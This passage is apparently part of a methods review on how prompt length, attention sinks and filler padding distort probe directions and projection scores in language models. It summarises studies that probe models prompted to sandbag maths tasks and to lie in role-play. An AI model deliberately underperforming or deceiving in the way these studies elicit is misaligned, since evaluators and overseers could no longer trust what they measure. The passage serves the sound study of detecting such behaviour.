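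The leaked sink component shrinks quickly as prompts get longer, but the concept's component is also small. With prompts of 100 and 90 tokens, the sink component still has a norm of 0.67, more than half that of the concept's component.

Concept-bearing and neutral prompts should match in length pair by pair, or at least have the same length distribution. The leak depends on the average of 1/n, which can differ between sets with the same average length. If every concept-bearing prompt has 20 tokens, while half the neutral ones have 10 and half have 30, both sets average 20 tokens, but their averages of 1/n are 0.050 and 0.067. This difference leaves a sink component of norm 10.

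Leaving out the first token removes the sink component but not the effect of position. With a last-token readout, the computed direction is 1.2v plus the difference between the position components at n₊ and n₋. If that difference has norm 1 and is orthogonal to v, the computed direction has a cosine of only 0.77 with v, and its scores will depend on position whenever it is used.

### Matching the contrast pairs

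Contrast pairs often differ in more than the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds such pairs automatically, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as differences that can enter the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measured how well surface features separate the two classes in its data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, length alone scored 0.595 for evaluation awareness and 0.799 for refusal. Counts of individual words scored 0.993 for both, so matching length would still leave other surface differences between the classes.

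That study drops the BOS token and whitespace-only tokens before averaging. It also found that Windows-style line breaks had survived a file conversion, changed how the text split into tokens, and reversed the sign of a headline result. Researchers should therefore match token counts in the exact string the model receives, rather than word counts. Even a pair like "honest" and "dishonest" can differ by a token in some tokenizers.

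In an early solution, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used padding to match prompt lengths. Their method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* computes a steering vector from as few as two prompts. They add tokens to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number, then subtract the activations position by position. This cancels the part of each activation that depends on position, and if both prompts start with the same token, it cancels that token's activation exactly. But in one of their pairs, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", the subtraction compares different words from the second word on, and words with padding at the end.

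Writing both prompts to the same length is cleaner. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, when they looked for models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems under two system prompts. Its accuracy was 61.41% when told to imitate a much weaker model and 82.34% when told to do its best. They kept the problems that the model got right only when told to do its best, and trained linear probes on the activations over the answers.

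The answers come after the system prompt, so a longer prompt would push every answer token to a later position. Taylor and colleagues wrote the helpful prompt to match the length of the sandbagging prompt so that the probe would not learn this shift. They didn't report results with unequal prompts, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but it may be modest because both prompts run to several hundred words and position seems to have little effect that far into a text. Matching the prompts also only equalizes where the answers start, so if wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, their tokens still have later positions on average.

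When researchers can't rewrite the prompts, they can try to remove length from the activations, as *Trust, but Don't Verify* did. The two classes in that study had similar average lengths in all three subject areas: 379 and 384 tokens, 418 and 444, and 438 and 479. With a mean readout and the norms of the invented example, even the last pair, which has the largest gap, would leave a sink component with a norm of only about 0.12. Yet length alone separated the classes with an AUC of 0.81. So a high AUC for length means that length could explain a result, but it doesn't measure how much length contributed to the direction.

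*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) removed the linear effect of prompt length from every coordinate of the activations. This lowered the AUC of a probe that predicts whether a model's code will be correct from 0.881 to 0.842, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. This is good evidence that the probe uses more than length. Some of the lost AUC may have come from real information about difficulty, though, if longer prompts describe harder problems. A correction that is linear in the number of tokens, n, can also miss part of the effect. If activations are averaged over tokens including the first, the mean varies linearly with 1/n, so the regression should include 1/n as well as n.

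### Baselines of the same length

Scores can depend on length even when the direction is clean, so each score needs a baseline from texts of the same length. Let B(n) be the average score of neutral texts with n tokens, computed with the same readout and template. The baseline-corrected score of an n-token text is its raw score minus B(n).

In the invented example, a 100-token text containing the concept has a mean score of 3.47. This is 1.19 above a neutral text of the same length, which scores 2.28, but 1.33 below a 10-token neutral text, which scores 4.80. The concept therefore seems present or absent depending on which baseline is used.

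For a mean readout, this correction gives the same result as subtracting position means. A length-matched baseline also works for a maximum readout, which position means can't correct. In the earlier example without sinks, the expected maximum for neutral text rose from 3.23 at 10 tokens to 4.01 at 100. Concept-bearing text scored 1.20 higher than neutral text at both lengths, so subtracting B(n) gives 1.20 at both.

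The simplest way to match length is to pair each text with one neutral text of the same length, but this adds noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.13. Subtracting the average score of 25 neutral texts instead reduces this to 0.82. Exact pairing can also distort the sample. If concept-bearing texts mostly have 200 to 400 tokens and neutral texts 20 to 60, the few possible pairs match unusually short concept-bearing texts with unusually long neutral ones.

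Grouping texts into length bins keeps more of the data, but short texts need much narrower bins than long ones because the neutral mean score in the example changes fastest at short lengths. Keeping the change in this score within each bin below 0.12, a tenth of the concept's effect, requires a separate bin for 10-token texts, while one bin can cover 100 to 175 tokens and another can cover everything above 234. Fitting a smooth curve to the neutral scores avoids bin edges, provided the curve has the right shape.

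### Truncation

The researcher can make any number of neutral texts with exactly n tokens by cutting long neutral passages to the length of each scored text, as in the test for length trends. The scored texts stay whole, so they lose none of the concept. With a last-token readout, the neutral texts should also end at a sentence boundary or in the same fixed words as the scored texts.

Truncating the scored texts is riskier because it can remove the concept. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains the concept in one 100-token passage, which is equally likely to start anywhere it fits. Keeping only the first 100 tokens has about an 11% chance of including any of that passage. Truncation therefore suits concepts that run through a whole text better than those that appear in only one passage.

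A researcher who has to shorten texts can check the result by also lengthening the short ones. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) did both in a study of brain responses rather than projection scores. It measured how much visual information adds to a text description of an image when predicting those responses, and compared short captions with longer narratives. The difference changed sign both when the study shortened the narratives and when it joined four captions to match a narrative's length (41.7 words on average, compared with 41.3). Shortening removes content and joining adds it, so their agreement makes it more likely that length caused the original result.

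### Filler padding

Filler can lengthen a text without adding relevant content. In a model that generates text, filler placed after the text doesn't change the text's activations, and a last-token readout would score the filler instead. Filler placed before the text moves the last token to the desired position, but every token of the text can then attend to the filler. The model must also be able to attend to the filler for it to work. Padding tokens are normally masked, so *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) had to unmask them to test how up to 128 of them change a model's activations and behaviour.

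With a mean readout, neutral filler dilutes the concept. In the invented example, a 10-token text containing the concept scores 1.08 above neutral text of the same length. With 90 neutral filler tokens added, its mean score is 2.39, only 0.11 above neutral text of 100 tokens. Leaving the filler out of the average restores the concept's weight, but the first token then makes up a tenth of the average again.

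Filler usually affects the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a model that was 90.6% accurate at multiplication after ten examples. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy on exam-style questions in every model tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses its end-of-sequence token as padding.

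The placement of filler also matters. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models on recalling two facts and adding them. Fifty counting tokens between the question and the answer raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, but filler before the question did not help. Filler before the question may therefore be less disruptive, though these experiments measured answer accuracy, not projections.

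Repeating one token is an especially poor choice, because the copies can become new sinks. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that a repeated token's norm in Llama 2 rises with the number of repetitions until it is similar to that of the BOS token. A token that attends to many copies of itself receives an average of nearly identical value vectors, so the first attention layer's output is almost the same as for the first token, which can attend only to itself. The same few neurons then increase the norms of both the first token and the copies. Switching those neurons off lowered both norms.

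Even a few such sinks would distort a baseline. If 10 of the 90 filler tokens after a 10-token neutral text each had a projection of 30, like the first token, the mean score would be 5.08 instead of 2.28. Runs of similar but not identical tokens can also create sinks, so varying the filler slightly may not help. Ordinary neutral sentences are safer, although they add content.

### A deception measure with padded prompts

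The deception study *Rift* shows how hard it is to interpret a padded control. Its lies came from role-play prompts, which were longer than the direct questions that produced honest answers. The study put repeated "Note:" tokens before the honest prompts until the token counts matched. Its measure, the rank of the activations, was

1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

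for the matrix with one activation per row, which is higher when the activations spread over more directions.

On 20 facts in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, padding raised the honest prompts' average from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies' average of 0.238. This is why the lie-to-honest ratio fell from 1.489 to 1.326, as mentioned earlier. The lie still scored higher for all 20 facts. Padding with real sentences might have closed more of the gap, because copies of the same token point in similar directions and so add little to the rank. The result is good evidence that token count alone doesn't explain the measure, but weaker evidence about how much token count contributes.

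A related test in the same study trained a linear classifier on one model's lies and applied it to another's, after converting the activations to a common form. With padded honest prompts, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 kept an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. An AUC near zero means the classifier still separates the classes but ranks them in the wrong order. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the filler, and the test could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the padding itself.

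Padding only one class also creates a new difference between the classes. Every honest prompt in this test contained filler and no lying prompt did, so a classifier could succeed by detecting "Note:". The AUC for transfer between languages stayed at 1.000 after padding, but the added filler weakens the study's claim that this transfer can't depend on prompt length. Honest role-play prompts of the same length as the lying prompts, like the matched prompts of Taylor and colleagues, would be a better control.

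### When the concept changes the length

Length is a confound when something other than the concept makes one group of texts longer. But the concept itself can also make texts longer. For instance, a model that takes on an expert persona may write longer answers because it explains more. Length is then a mediator, meaning that the concept affects the outcome partly through length, and matching on length removes that part of the effect.

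Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, treat length in this way. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. One of the eight, the largest Qwen model, also graded the answers on scales from 1 to 5. Answers with a persona were systematically longer. For the four Qwen models, they compared the persona's effect in all pairs, in pairs where one answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other, and after a regression adjustment for length:

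| Quality graded | All pairs | Similar lengths | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correct domain knowledge | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The adjusted column estimates what effect the persona would have if it didn't change the length of answers. If the regression is right, about 63% of the gain in expert depth comes through length. The gain still isn't spurious, since a user who asks for an expert does get a longer, deeper answer.

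The matched pairs need some caution because a pair qualifies only if the persona added little text, and in many of these pairs the persona may have had little effect of any kind. The matching is also too loose for short texts. In the invented example, a 20% increase from 10 to 12 tokens would change the neutral mean score by 0.47, while a 20% increase from 100 to 120 tokens would change it by only 0.05.

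Extra text can change a projection score through its content. It also reduces the first token's share of the average and moves later tokens to new positions, which affects projection scores but not the grades given to answers. These mechanical effects are errors even when the concept caused the extra length. Comparing each answer with neutral texts of the same length removes these effects without discarding long answers. Comparing only answers of equal length also removes the effect of the added content.

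Whether length itself counts toward the score then depends on whether the per-token projections are averaged or summed. The mean for a text containing the concept is 1.08 above its baseline at 10 tokens and 1.19 above at 100. The sum is 10.8 above at 10 tokens and 118.8 above at 100, so it also counts the additional text that the concept produced in an answer.

Longer answers can also change the concept direction even when positions are matched. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that activations linearly encode how many tokens a model has yet to write. Adding part of the direction that encodes this count to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B produced average answer lengths from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the strength, compared with 227 without steering. If answers that show a trait have 200 tokens and the others have 100, the number of tokens still to come averages about 100 in the first set and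 50 in the second. The difference between the sets' mean activations over answer tokens, which the persona vectors method uses, could therefore include a component for remaining length.

Truncating 200-token answers to match 100-token ones widens the gap in how many tokens remain. Over the first 100 tokens of a 200-token answer, about 150 remain on average, so the gap between the sets grows from 50 to 100. Choosing answers that end naturally at the same length removes the gap, but those examples are less typical. Whether to remove it depends on the concept, because a tendency to write more may belong in a direction for thoroughness but should not affect one for honesty.
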